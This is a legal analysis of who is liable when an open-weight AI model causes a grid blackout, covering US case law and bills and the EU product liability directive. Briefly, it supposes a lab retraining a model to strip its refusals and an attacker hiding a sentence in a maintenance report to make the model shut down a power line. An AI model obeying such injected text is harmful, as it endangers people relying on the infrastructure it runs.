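The main example involving AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide in which the plaintiff also sued Google as a maker of a component in the chatbot app. Character Technologies' founders had previously developed a language model at Google, which had refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025). The plaintiff alleged that the model behind the app had also begun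 at Google. Eric Goldman's blog lists further allegations, including that Google contributed technology to the app's design and gave Character Technologies access to its cloud infrastructure.

Google argued that the complaint identified no Google part in the app and no substantial role in integrating one, Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reports. But the judge let the claim continue. Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement" supported the theory that it had substantially participated, according to the order, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A Google spokesperson denied that the company had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reported.

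*Garcia* offers victims little help against a laboratory that only publishes weights. The plaintiff alleged that Google and Character Technologies had shared staff, technology and infrastructure, whereas A and C have had no contact. But many open-weight developers also sell hosting or consulting. If A had hosted C's system and helped to design it, the victims could use *Garcia* to argue that A took part in the integration.

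### The seller's liability for free parts

Company C is liable for its whole product, even if the defect came from A. *O'Neil* restates this principle, citing *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), which also extended strict liability to retailers. A business that resold C's software could therefore be liable too, although many states now protect some sellers that did not make the product.

C's liability doesn't depend on whether it paid for the model. If contaminated flour makes a bakery's customers ill, the bakery is liable whether it bought the flour or got it for free. C chose to put the model in charge of a grid and can include the cost of insurance in its price, so the rule is less harsh than it may seem when C had no way to find the flaw. The victims may have a separate claim over C's own design, because a safer product might have included a check on the model's commands.

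C's position is almost the reverse of its position under the ARCH Act, which exempts integrators.

### "As is" licences

Open-weight licences commonly provide the model "as is", so the developer makes no promises about its quality. C accepts that term by using the model under such a licence. If the model is useless for grid control, C generally cannot recover the cost of its wasted work or its lost profits from A.

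The families of the 120 people who died never agreed to the licence, so it cannot take away their claims. Until the early 20th century, the lack of a contract would usually have defeated those claims. Sharkey describes how *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) changed this. Previously, only the dealer who had bought a car from the manufacturer could sue it over a defect. After the case, drivers and pedestrians could sue too. Another company had supplied the wheel that collapsed on MacPherson's car, but Buick was still liable because it could have inspected the wheel. Under the 1998 Restatement, a disclaimer cannot defeat a claim for personal injury from a new product, even when the injured person bought it.

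The licence could still affect how A and C share the cost. Suppose C pays the victims and then sues A for contribution. A would point to the common licence term that excludes liability for "any claim". C could reply that it is recovering A's share of what both owed the victims, not complaining about the model's quality. The outcome would depend on the licence's wording and on state law. A licence that expressly required C to repay A for claims by third parties would help A much more.

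A general disclaimer is also a poor warning, because "no warranty of any kind" does not describe a danger that C could avoid. A note that the model sometimes confuses the rows of long tables would describe one, and ignoring it might increase C's share of the blame.

### When further training becomes a substantial alteration

The 1965 Restatement made a seller strictly liable for a dangerous product only if the product reached the user "without substantial change". It left open whether a seller was liable when it expected someone else to change the product. It said the answer would probably depend on whether responsibility for finding and preventing the danger had shifted to the company that made the change.

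Courts disagree about whether a manufacturer is liable when someone else modifies its product and the modified product injures someone. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine injured a worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the machine's design, even if it could have foreseen the change. Courts in many other states would hold the manufacturer liable if the change was foreseeable and a reasonable design would have guarded against it.

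New York has softened its rule in two ways that could matter for open weights. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a shop had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and the court held that the manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn of the danger of using the grinder without it. Under *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which concerned a forklift with a detachable overhead guard, a manufacturer may remain liable for the design if it deliberately made the machine usable without its safety feature.

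Suppose B retrains A's model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A would compare B to the employer who cut a hole in the gate. The victims would compare A's weights to the forklift, because A published them in a form that lets anyone remove the refusals, under a licence that permits modification. But nobody has found a reliable way to prevent people from removing the safeguards in published weights, so A could reply that its only safer option was not to publish.

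B's changes will usually be less drastic, such as training the model on electrical manuals or compressing it to fit on a cheaper computer. If a flaw in A's original model survives and causes the blackout, B's changes do not excuse A, since they did not cause the harm. If the compression makes the model misread numbers that it used to read correctly, B has created the defect and A has a strong defence. In both cases B has supplied a defective component to C, so B could be liable even for a flaw it inherited from A.

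### The Frontier AI Product Liability Act

The Future of Life Institute's Frontier AI Product Liability Act, a model bill for state legislatures, would settle several of these questions. It would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Victims would still have to prove a defect, but the harm would not have to be catastrophic. As of December 2026, no legislature appears to have introduced the bill.

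The product liability bill would cover many more developers than the ARCH Act, because a company would have to meet only one of two tests, computing or capability, rather than both. The bill's capability test is also easier to meet. It requires that a model could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or a major infrastructure failure if it operated without meaningful human control, whereas the ARCH Act's test requires that it could cause a catastrophe. Laboratory B could therefore be a frontier developer even if it had spent only a few thousand dollars on retraining A's model. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a two-page summary, instead describes the covered models as ones trained with 10^26 operations.

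Under the bill, a developer would no longer be the manufacturer if another person had substantially altered the model. The developer would have to prove that the alteration changed the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way that it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. The person who made the alteration would then be the manufacturer for that harm.

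An open-weight developer could rarely use this exception. It does not cover routine fine-tuning or any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Anyone who publishes weights knows that other people can remove the safeguards, so if B removed them, A would probably remain a manufacturer. This is close to the opposite of the result in *Robinson*, and it may discourage laboratories from publishing even carefully tested weights.

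Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable if the model was defective and their own acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm. Distributors include businesses that host or resell a model. Deployers include anyone who uses one, even for their own purposes, so the term covers the grid operator as well as C. The two-page summary confusingly limits liability to frontier developers in one place but includes distributors and deployers in another.

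The bill also lists factors for judging whether a model is defective, some of which would count against open weights. A court would have to consider whether a person could realistically have overridden the model, and whether the developer monitored it after release and had a process for updating or withdrawing it. A cannot monitor or withdraw C's copy. Developers would also have to keep records for six years, including logs of the model's behaviour. If A could not produce those logs, the court could assume they would have hurt its case, even though A never had access to them. A legislature could fix this by requiring only records that a developer can collect.

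The bill is clearer than the ARCH Act about old models. It would apply to any harm that occurred after it took effect, regardless of when the developer released the model, so a laboratory could be subject to the new rules for weights it had published years earlier.

### California's AB 316 and the federal AI LEAD Act

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, could apply to A, B and C.

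The law does not impose liability on anyone who would otherwise have had none. C could not escape liability by arguing that the model had shut down a power line on its own, but it could still present evidence that the flaw was in A's weights. A could likewise argue that C's use was unforeseeable or that C was more to blame. Few courts would probably have accepted the forbidden defence anyway, because a manufacturer is normally responsible for what its product does.

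The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would make larger changes at the federal level. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. A business that deployed a system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. B's retraining might count as a substantial modification, while C might avoid liability under the bill if it used B's version unchanged and as intended.

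The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, so C could use it to challenge A's "as is" clause. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and as of December 2026 it does not appear to have passed either chamber. Unless Congress enacts it first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The blackout with two different causes

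Suppose first that A's weights contain a flaw that makes the model swap rows when it reads a long table. A could have removed the flaw with inexpensive extra training, and B's changes leave it in place. C's software gives the model a table of power lines, and the model shuts down the wrong line.

If a court finds that the flaw is a design defect, all three are liable, A and B for supplying a defective component and C for selling a defective product. Suppose the victims prove the same $2 billion in damages as before, and the jury assigns 60% of the responsibility to A, 10% to B and 30% to C. A can pay in full, B has no money, and C has $100 million including its insurance. In a state with full joint and several liability, the victims can collect everything, mostly from A. Some states instead limit each defendant to its own share, so the victims could not collect $700 million of their damages.

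Now suppose that A's weights read tables correctly, but C's software sends ten-minute-old readings to the model. The model answers correctly for those readings, but the answer is wrong for the current state of the grid. A and B supplied sound components and had no part in C's design, so they owe nothing. C is liable for the full $2 billion but can pay only $100 million.

| Cause of the blackout | How the state divides liability | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victims' unpaid losses |
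|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in A's weights | Joint and several | $1.9bn | $0 | $0.1bn | $0 |
| Flaw in A's weights | Own share only | $1.2bn | $0 | $0.1bn | $0.7bn |
| C's old readings | Either | $0 | $0 | $0.1bn | $1.9bn |
| C's old readings, after A's engineers helped design the system (50% each) | Joint and several | $1.9bn | $0 | $0.1bn | $0 |
| C's old readings, after A's engineers helped design the system (50% each) | Own share only | $1.0bn | $0 | $0.1bn | $0.9bn |

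The Frontier AI Product Liability Act might not help the victims of C's old readings, because it imposes joint liability only if the model itself was defective. The victims might argue that the model was defective because A had no way to stop it after release. The ARCH Act does not require a defect, so A would owe the full $2 billion for C's mistake if A was a frontier developer and the court accepted that A's model had caused the blackout.

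## When does European law exempt free and open-source software?

If the blackout happened in the European Union, its victims could rely on product liability rules that expressly cover software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the EU's 27 member states to pass laws that make the manufacturer of a defective product compensate the people whom the defect harms, however careful the manufacturer was. But the directive exempts free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". Laboratory A's liability could therefore depend on its licence and on whether its activity was commercial.

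### What the directive covers

Victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public can rightly expect or the law requires. Products include software, whether it runs on a customer's computer or on the developer's servers, and anyone who develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Kiefer notes in *Software providers beware* that lawyers had disputed whether software was a product under the previous directive, from 1985.

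Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, injury, lost personal data and damaged property, but not for property they used exclusively for professional purposes. The families of the 120 people who died in the blackout could claim, as could the owners of up to $300 million in private property. Most or all of the $1.1 billion in business property would fall outside the directive.

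The new directive has no catastrophe threshold, so a person hurt in a minor accident has the same kind of claim as the victim of a disaster. It abolishes the 1985 directive's exclusion of property damage below €500 and stops member states from capping what a manufacturer owes. Germany previously capped liability for deaths and injuries at €85 million, according to Kiefer.

### Models released before 9 December 2026

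The published text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applied the new rules to products that reached the market "after 9 December 2026" and kept the old rules for products that reached it before that date. Neither set of rules would have covered a product first supplied on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a one-line correction from May, changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

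Which rules apply depends on when somebody first supplied the product in the EU in the course of business, not when the accident happened. If Laboratory A released a model commercially in November 2026 and it caused a blackout in 2030, the 1985 rules would apply, and the victims would have to persuade a court that those rules covered software as a product. Claims generally expire ten years after a product reaches the market. The two sets of rules will therefore operate side by side for about a decade, as Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out.

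The rule is harder to apply to downloads. EU product safety law treats each unit separately, so a toaster that leaves the factory in 2027 is a new product even if its design is ten years old. The directive does not specify whether each download of an old file is also a new product. If it is, a developer that left its 2025 weights online could come under the new rules without doing anything further. A developer would argue that it published one product once, and that reading is easier to apply because the copies are identical and often nobody knows when a particular one was made.

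A substantial modification resets the date that determines whether the new rules cover a product. If Laboratory B substantially modifies an old model and supplies its version commercially in 2027, the new rules cover B's version. They also cover a product that Company C first sells in 2027, even if it contains an older model.

### Progress in the member states

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their national laws, and many will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summer survey, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

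That makes at least four countries, though Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), from early November, counts only Hungary and Croatia as complete. Ireland's ministry has indicated that it will meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that no draft law had appeared. The UK's post-Brexit agreement with the EU requires Northern Ireland to adopt the new rules too.

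A delay would matter to victims because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, confirmed this in *Faccini Dori* (1994). If Spain misses the deadline, a Spanish victim would have to sue Laboratory A under Spain's existing law. Spanish judges would have to interpret that law, as far as its wording allows, in line with the directive. The victim might also be able to claim compensation from the Spanish state for the delay.

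### Are weights software or information?

The directive does not define "software", so a court would first have to decide whether a file of weights qualifies. The German government's bill to implement the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), does not define the term either, and the accompanying memorandum presents this as a way to keep the law open to new technology. In its lobbying entry *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the internet industry association eco objected to the lack of a definition.

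The directive does not treat information as a product. Its recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the binding articles, give media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. The Court of Justice had already made a similar distinction in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of the intended two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

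A developer could argue that weights are closer to source code than to a program, because they do nothing until other software loads them. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, gives this argument some support by treating a model as one part of an AI system, not as a system in itself. A developer that won this argument would fall outside the directive even if it had sold the weights.

The victims' argument that the weights are a product is stronger. A computer executes a model, whereas source code is something people read, and the recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The same model would clearly be a product if A ran it on its own servers, and the directive aims to protect victims equally regardless of the technology. Many releases also include the code needed to run the weights. The dispute may matter less once Company C has built the weights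 into its software, because the directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible".

### Can anyone run, study, change and redistribute the model?

If weights are software, they must also be free and open-source to qualify for the exemption. According to Recital 14, the developers of such software share its source code openly, and its licence lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software.

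Neither part applies neatly to a model. A model has no exact equivalent of source code. The closest candidates are the weights, the training code and the training data, and the directive does not settle what would count. Mozilla's survey of open releases suggests that very few models would qualify if a court required the training data information that the Open Source Initiative asks for. If the court instead accepted the weights, because people modify a model by changing them, most models with a permissive licence would qualify.

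Licences are easier to judge. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use for both programs and models, grants all the listed freedoms and mainly requires users to keep its notices. A research-only licence plainly fails. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro probably fails too, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement. The recital requires freedom for "anyone", so the model would not qualify even if a small business unaffected by the restriction caused the harm.

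It is less clear whether the exemption covers software whose licence bans particular uses, such as building weapons. Traditional definitions of open source do not allow such bans, but the recital does not explicitly require freedom to use the software for every purpose.

### When is a free release commercial?

A release can be commercial even if it is free. The directive covers products that a business supplies "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Recital 26 gives two examples of free supply that still has an economic character: products in a sponsoring campaign and products made for a publicly funded service.

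The second example resembles the facts of *Veedfald* (2001), a case under the old directive. A Danish public hospital flushed a donated kidney with a defective fluid from another public hospital's pharmacy, and the kidney became unusable. The authority that owned both hospitals argued that it had not made the fluid for an economic purpose, because taxes paid for the treatment. The Court of Justice rejected the argument.

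Under Recital 14, supply is also commercial if the developer provides the software in exchange for personal data and uses the data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. For example, some developers require a name and an email address before people can download a model. The release is commercial if the developer passes those addresses to its sales team, but the data alone does not make it commercial if the developer uses the addresses only to fix security flaws. The three permitted purposes are narrow. Read literally, the recital would count a university's release as commercial if the university required email addresses to report the number of users to its funder.

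Putting a model on an open repository such as Hugging Face does not by itself make the release commercial, and neither does contributing to someone else's open-source project. Supply by a non-profit organisation is also non-commercial "in principle", unless it takes place in the course of a commercial activity. That exception is circular, because the European Parliament and Council did not define "commercial activity". But non-profit status is not enough on its own, so a foundation that sold its model would not be exempt.

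The exemption is also ambiguous because it covers software "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity, which could be read literally to mean that either one is enough. If a university developed a model for research and gave it to a spin-off company that then sold it, the spin-off would be exempt on this reading because the development was not commercial. A court would probably reject this result, since Recital 14 applies the directive to any software supplied for a price.

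A developer that says it had no commercial purpose would probably have to prove it. The directive puts the burden of proof on a manufacturer that claims it did not place its product on the market, and Recital 14 treats exempt software as never placed on the market.

### Four ways to release the same model

Suppose first that Laboratory A is a university group. It trains the model with a public research grant and publishes the weights under the Apache licence, without selling anything or collecting data. If a court accepts the weights as open-source software, A is almost certainly exempt. *Veedfald* would weigh against the exemption if the university had built the model to run its own hospital and later shared a copy, because the hospital's use would be economic. A court might still treat the publication as a separate, non-commercial act. The text also does not settle whether the exemption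 applies if a company paid for the research in return for early access.

Now suppose that A is a company that publishes the same weights under the same licence and invites users to try its paid hosting. A would probably not be exempt. The release looks much like the free shampoo in American law, and the reference to sponsoring campaigns suggests that European courts would also consider it commercial. A could argue that Recital 14 mentions only payment in money or data, and that its users give neither. This argument is weak because the recital separately denies the exemption to repository releases made in the course of a commercial activity, which would be unnecessary if only payment counted. The case would be closer if A had no paid service and published the model only to impress investors or attract engineers.

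In the third version, A's licence requires large companies to negotiate a separate agreement, as Moonshot's does. The model is then probably not free and open-source software, so the exemption is unavailable. A is still not automatically liable, because the directive covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whatever their licence. The separate agreements are good evidence that A's supply is commercial. A university that published a model under a research-only licence would fail the open-source test, but it could still avoid liability by proving that it had never placed the model on the market.

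In the last version, A releases the model to everyone under the Apache licence and sells technical support. Recital 14 mentions a price for the software but not a price for support, so it gives no clear answer. If C is not one of A's fifty paying customers, A could argue that C's download was a separate supply with no commercial element. The victims would argue that A uses free copies to find customers. A's position would be stronger if an unrelated company sold the support and A received none of the money.

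Timing could also matter, as it could in American law. A copy that A supplied before it began selling support might be exempt, while a copy supplied later might not be.

### The AI Act's test for open models

The AI Act exempts some developers of open models from writing technical documentation and giving information to businesses that build on the model. It does not decide who must compensate victims. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. Unlike the product liability directive, the AI Act explicitly mentions weights. It does not require open developers to publish the training data, but they must still publish a summary of it.

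The European Commission explained the test in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models. A licence fails if it allows only research or restricts use by companies with more than a certain number of users. The developer also must not charge for the model, including by requiring users to buy support, though optional paid support is allowed. A judge deciding a product liability case could borrow this reasoning, but the guidelines are not binding and concern a different law.

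The relief does not apply to models that the AI Act classes as a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the ARCH Act's threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above the AI Act's threshold.

The exemption from product liability applies regardless of a model's size. A non-profit laboratory could publish a very powerful model under the Apache licence, owe all the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models, and still be exempt from product liability. A company that publishes a smaller model to advertise its hosting may qualify for the AI Act's relief because nobody has to buy the hosting, yet still be liable as a manufacturer because the release was promotional.

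### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. Its first duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Most of the other requirements apply from December 2027.

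This law also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and its recitals explain in more detail what counts as commercial. Under them, supply counts as commercial if the developer charges more for technical support than its actual costs, or intends to make money through other services on its platform. Accepting donations that exceed the software's costs also counts if the developer intends to make a profit.

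Lawmakers signed the Cyber Resilience Act and the product liability directive on the same day in October 2024, but mentioned support only in the Act. A developer could argue that lawmakers deliberately left it out of the directive. Victims could argue that "commercial activity" should mean the same thing in both laws. The victims' reading seems more natural, but Kiefer reports that lawyers are still discussing the scope of both exemptions.

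The Cyber Resilience Act also has a category that the directive lacks, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A typical steward is a foundation that maintains a program thousands of businesses rely on. Stewards have lighter duties, such as adopting a security policy and cooperating with the authorities, and regulators cannot fine them.

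A foundation that looked after an open-weight model might be a steward if the model counts as software, which this law defines as computer code. Under product liability law, a court would still have to decide separately whether the foundation had developed the model and whether it supplied the model commercially.

The four versions of Laboratory A's release show how much the laws can differ. The table is based on the assumptions that weights count as software under each law and that the model is below the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold.

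| Release | Exempt from product liability? | Relief under the AI Act? | Outside the Cyber Resilience Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University model, Apache licence | Almost certainly | Yes | Probably |
| Company model, Apache licence, promotes paid hosting | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| Company model, licence restricts large users | No | No | No |
| Company model, Apache licence, optional paid support | Unclear | Probably | Only if the price just covers costs |

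### Claims that remain against an exempt developer

The exemption removes only product liability. Victims can still sue a university for negligence under national law, and the company that builds an exempt model into a commercial product can be liable for the model's defects. The European Commission had intended to make negligence claims easier through an AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022 on the same day as the new product liability rules. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did.

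The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The blackout's victims would therefore have to prove that an exempt laboratory was negligent under their own country's rules.

Member states cannot make up for this by narrowing the open-source exemption, because the directive forbids them to adopt stricter product liability rules. They can keep other kinds of liability, including strict liability, if it is based on something other than a defect. So a member state could probably pass a law like the ARCH Act, which requires a catastrophe but not a defect. Under such a law, a non-commercial laboratory that was exempt from the directive could owe compensation for the whole blackout.

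## Under European law, what must the seller of a product containing an open model answer for?

Company C would be liable for a defect in Laboratory A's model even if A had given the model away and was exempt. Under Recital 15 of the directive, when a manufacturer builds non-commercial open-source software into a product and sells the product, victims should be able to claim against that manufacturer for the software's defects. They cannot claim against the software's developer, who placed nothing on the market. The ARCH Act instead makes the developer liable and exempts the integrator.

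### Liability for a free component

Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, points out that the exemption protects non-commercial developers, not open-source software as a type of product. A business that sells open-source software as part of a package is therefore liable for the whole package. If C adds 20,000 lines of its own code to A's billions of weights, C is liable for defects in both.

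Wagner also argues that the directive rests on the principle that liability should follow control over a risk. Recital 15 fits this principle imperfectly, because C decides which model to use and what it may do but may have no practical way to find a rare flaw in the weights. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes dividing an AI system into layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct, and making each company liable for the layers it controls. A would then be liable for the weights, but if A were also exempt, victims would have no product liability claim over them. Recital 15 avoids that gap, and C can refuse to build on a model that it cannot test well enough.

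### When the developer is commercial too

If A supplied its model commercially, A and C are jointly and severally liable for harm that a defect in the model causes. Laboratory B is too, if it supplied its version commercially. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) gives the example of a defective driving model that makes a car hit someone, in which case the model's developer would be liable alongside the carmaker.

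A would be liable only for its own component, so it would owe nothing if C's software sent ten-minute-old readings to a sound model. It also has a defence if it can prove that the finished product was defective because of C's design or because A had followed C's instructions. This is close to the American rule on components, although the directive has no separate rule for a supplier that helped to design the finished product.

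### Does an open licence authorise integration?

Several of the directive's rules depend on "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control over the integration of a component, or over a change to its product, if it does the work itself or authorises or consents to someone else doing it. It also has control while it can supply software updates, directly or through another company.

The definition is easy to apply to C, which put the model into its software itself. If the grid's engineers had later connected a different model to C's software without C's consent, C would not be liable for that model's defects. Under Recital 18, C would not have consented merely by making the connection possible, recommending certain brands, or failing to prohibit the connection.

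A's position is less clear, because the text does not settle whose control matters when a victim sues the maker of a component. Wagner thinks it is the component maker's control, so A would be liable only if it had agreed to the integration. But Recital 36 refers to the control of the finished product's manufacturer. On that reading, C's decision to use the model is enough, whether or not A agreed.

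If A's agreement does matter, the victims could point to its Apache licence, which expressly permits use in commercial products rather than just failing to prohibit it. A would reply that the licence is only a permission under copyright law, and that granting it merely lifted a prohibition on C copying the weights. The directive's main example of consent is also much more specific, as it involves the maker of a smart home appliance agreeing to let another company supply updates for that appliance.

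The wording favours the victims, but the definition treats integration and modification alike, so on their reading a licence that authorised C's integration would also authorise Laboratory B's retraining. A would then have "control" over changes it did not know about, and could be liable for dangers that B had created. The directive's rule on outside modifiers would also hardly ever apply to openly licensed software. A court could avoid these results by requiring consent to a particular use, which seems the more sensible reading.

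The weights are probably a product in their own right, so even if A won this argument, it could still be liable as their manufacturer for any defect they had when it released them. The meaning of "control" matters more for what happens after release.

### Changes by Laboratory B

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. A change is substantial if EU or national product safety rules treat it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

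Lawyers disagree on how to apply such a test to a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes Hacker and Holweg's 2025 proposal for the AI Act, which would treat minor fine-tuning and changes to a model's standing instructions as insubstantial, and heavier fine-tuning, training on human feedback and the removal of safeguards as substantial. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act suggest that a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. B could remove every refusal with a tiny fraction of that computing. Neither test binds a court in a product liability case.

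The condition about foresight could produce a strange result. If A's risk assessment predicts that people will remove the model's refusals, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss, and B then removes them, the change may not count as substantial, however dangerous it is, because A foresaw it. Wagner would instead count any change as substantial if it affects the safety of at least part of the product. This is simpler but hard to reconcile with the definition's wording. B might be liable in any case, since anyone who develops software is a manufacturer and B arguably developed a new model.

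A modifier has a defence if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This works well for a car with new seats and old brakes but badly for a model, because further training can change nearly all the weights at once. Suppose B retrains A's model on electrical manuals, and the new version swaps rows when it reads a long table. B could give the same table to A's original. If the original makes the same mistake, B has good evidence that the defect predates the retraining, but B would still have to persuade the court that an ability, such as reading tables, can be a "part".

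### Defects that appear later

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. If C replaces the model in its product in 2029 and the new model fails, C cannot avoid liability by proving that the version it sold in 2027 was safe.

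Suppose that in 2028 researchers discover that a hidden sentence in a maintenance report can make A's model shut down a power line. C could block such sentences with an update but does not, and an attacker uses one. C would be liable even if nobody knew about the weakness when C first sold the product. Wagner concludes that manufacturers have an implied duty to provide safety updates, although under Recital 51 the directive itself creates no such duty. In practice, a customer cannot use the directive to force C to write the update, but victims can make C pay for the resulting harm. If C supplies the update and the grid operator never installs it, C is not liable for the missing update.

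A can publish corrected weights, but it cannot install them on C's computers. According to Bertuzzi, a model that still receives updates counts as under its developer's control. Scévole de Cazotte, of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, objected that this idea of control does not account for how software keeps changing and how differently people deploy it. His objection has some force for open weights, because the definition requires only that a manufacturer be able to supply updates, and a working laboratory can nearly always train and upload another version. A's responsibility for keeping an old model safe could therefore continue for years after it has moved on to other work. If A publishes a fix and C fails to install it, Recital 51 should protect A.

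### Defects that nobody could have found

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the manufacturer had it. If a university had published a method that would have revealed the row-swapping flaw, C could not use the defence, even if none of its engineers had read the paper.

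The relevant period lasts as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control. If a flaw was undiscoverable in 2027 but is easy to find in 2030, and C can still update its product then, the defence no longer protects C.

Developers of AI models have an obvious reason to use this defence, because they often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. But Recital 32 provides that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A court could conclude that everyone knew the model might behave unpredictably, even if nobody could have predicted the particular failure. The defence would then rarely succeed for AI. It would be more likely to succeed if the court asked whether anyone could have found the specific flaw.

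### Harm partly caused by someone else

If a defective product and another person's act together cause harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. C therefore could not reduce what it owes the families by blaming the attacker who hid a sentence in the maintenance report, even though he would ordinarily be considered the main culprit.

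C is liable for a successful attack only if the product was defective. The claim would fail if C's defences were as good as the public could rightly expect and an exceptionally skilled group broke through them. The ARCH Act does not require a defect and would make the developer liable even in that case.

A court may reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault, for example by negligently failing to install an update. This would rarely matter in a blackout, since the people who died had no control over the grid's software. The grid operator's carelessness would not reduce the families' claims, because the operator is a third party.

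### Who bears the cost between A, B and C

A company that has paid the victims can seek contributions from the other companies liable under the directive, in amounts set by national law. If A is exempt, C has no such claim against it. C could still try to sue A for negligence or breach of contract, but A's "as is" licence would make that difficult. C might therefore bear the whole cost of a flaw in A's model.

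Even a commercial software maker can avoid contributing to compensation if it was a small enterprise when it placed the component on the market and the integrator agreed not to seek repayment from it. In EU law, a small enterprise generally has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, counting partner and linked companies. A 20-person laboratory that belongs to a large technology company would not qualify. The rule is meant to encourage innovation, and it does not reduce victims' legal rights because the integrator is still liable to them.

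A small developer would be unwise to rely on a standard open-source licence for this protection. The directive requires the integrator to have agreed to waive its right of recourse, and a general warranty disclaimer does not mention that right, so an explicit waiver would be safer.

It is unclear whether larger developers can use the same kind of clause. The permission for small companies would be largely pointless if every company had it. But the directive's general ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person, so national law might allow a large developer to demand a waiver. Bertuzzi expects that AI companies may ask for one, and warns that small businesses could have to pay for defects caused by a large supplier.

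### How long the liability lasts

Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and the company responsible. Claims also expire after ten years, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but ordinary updates do not.

The liability periods for a model and for the product containing it can end at different times. Suppose A commercially releases its weights in January 2027 and C starts selling its software in January 2031. If the blackout happens in 2038, the claim against A has probably expired, but C can still be liable for the flaw it inherited. An integrator that builds on an old model therefore takes on several years of liability that it may be unable to share.

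### Developers outside the European Union

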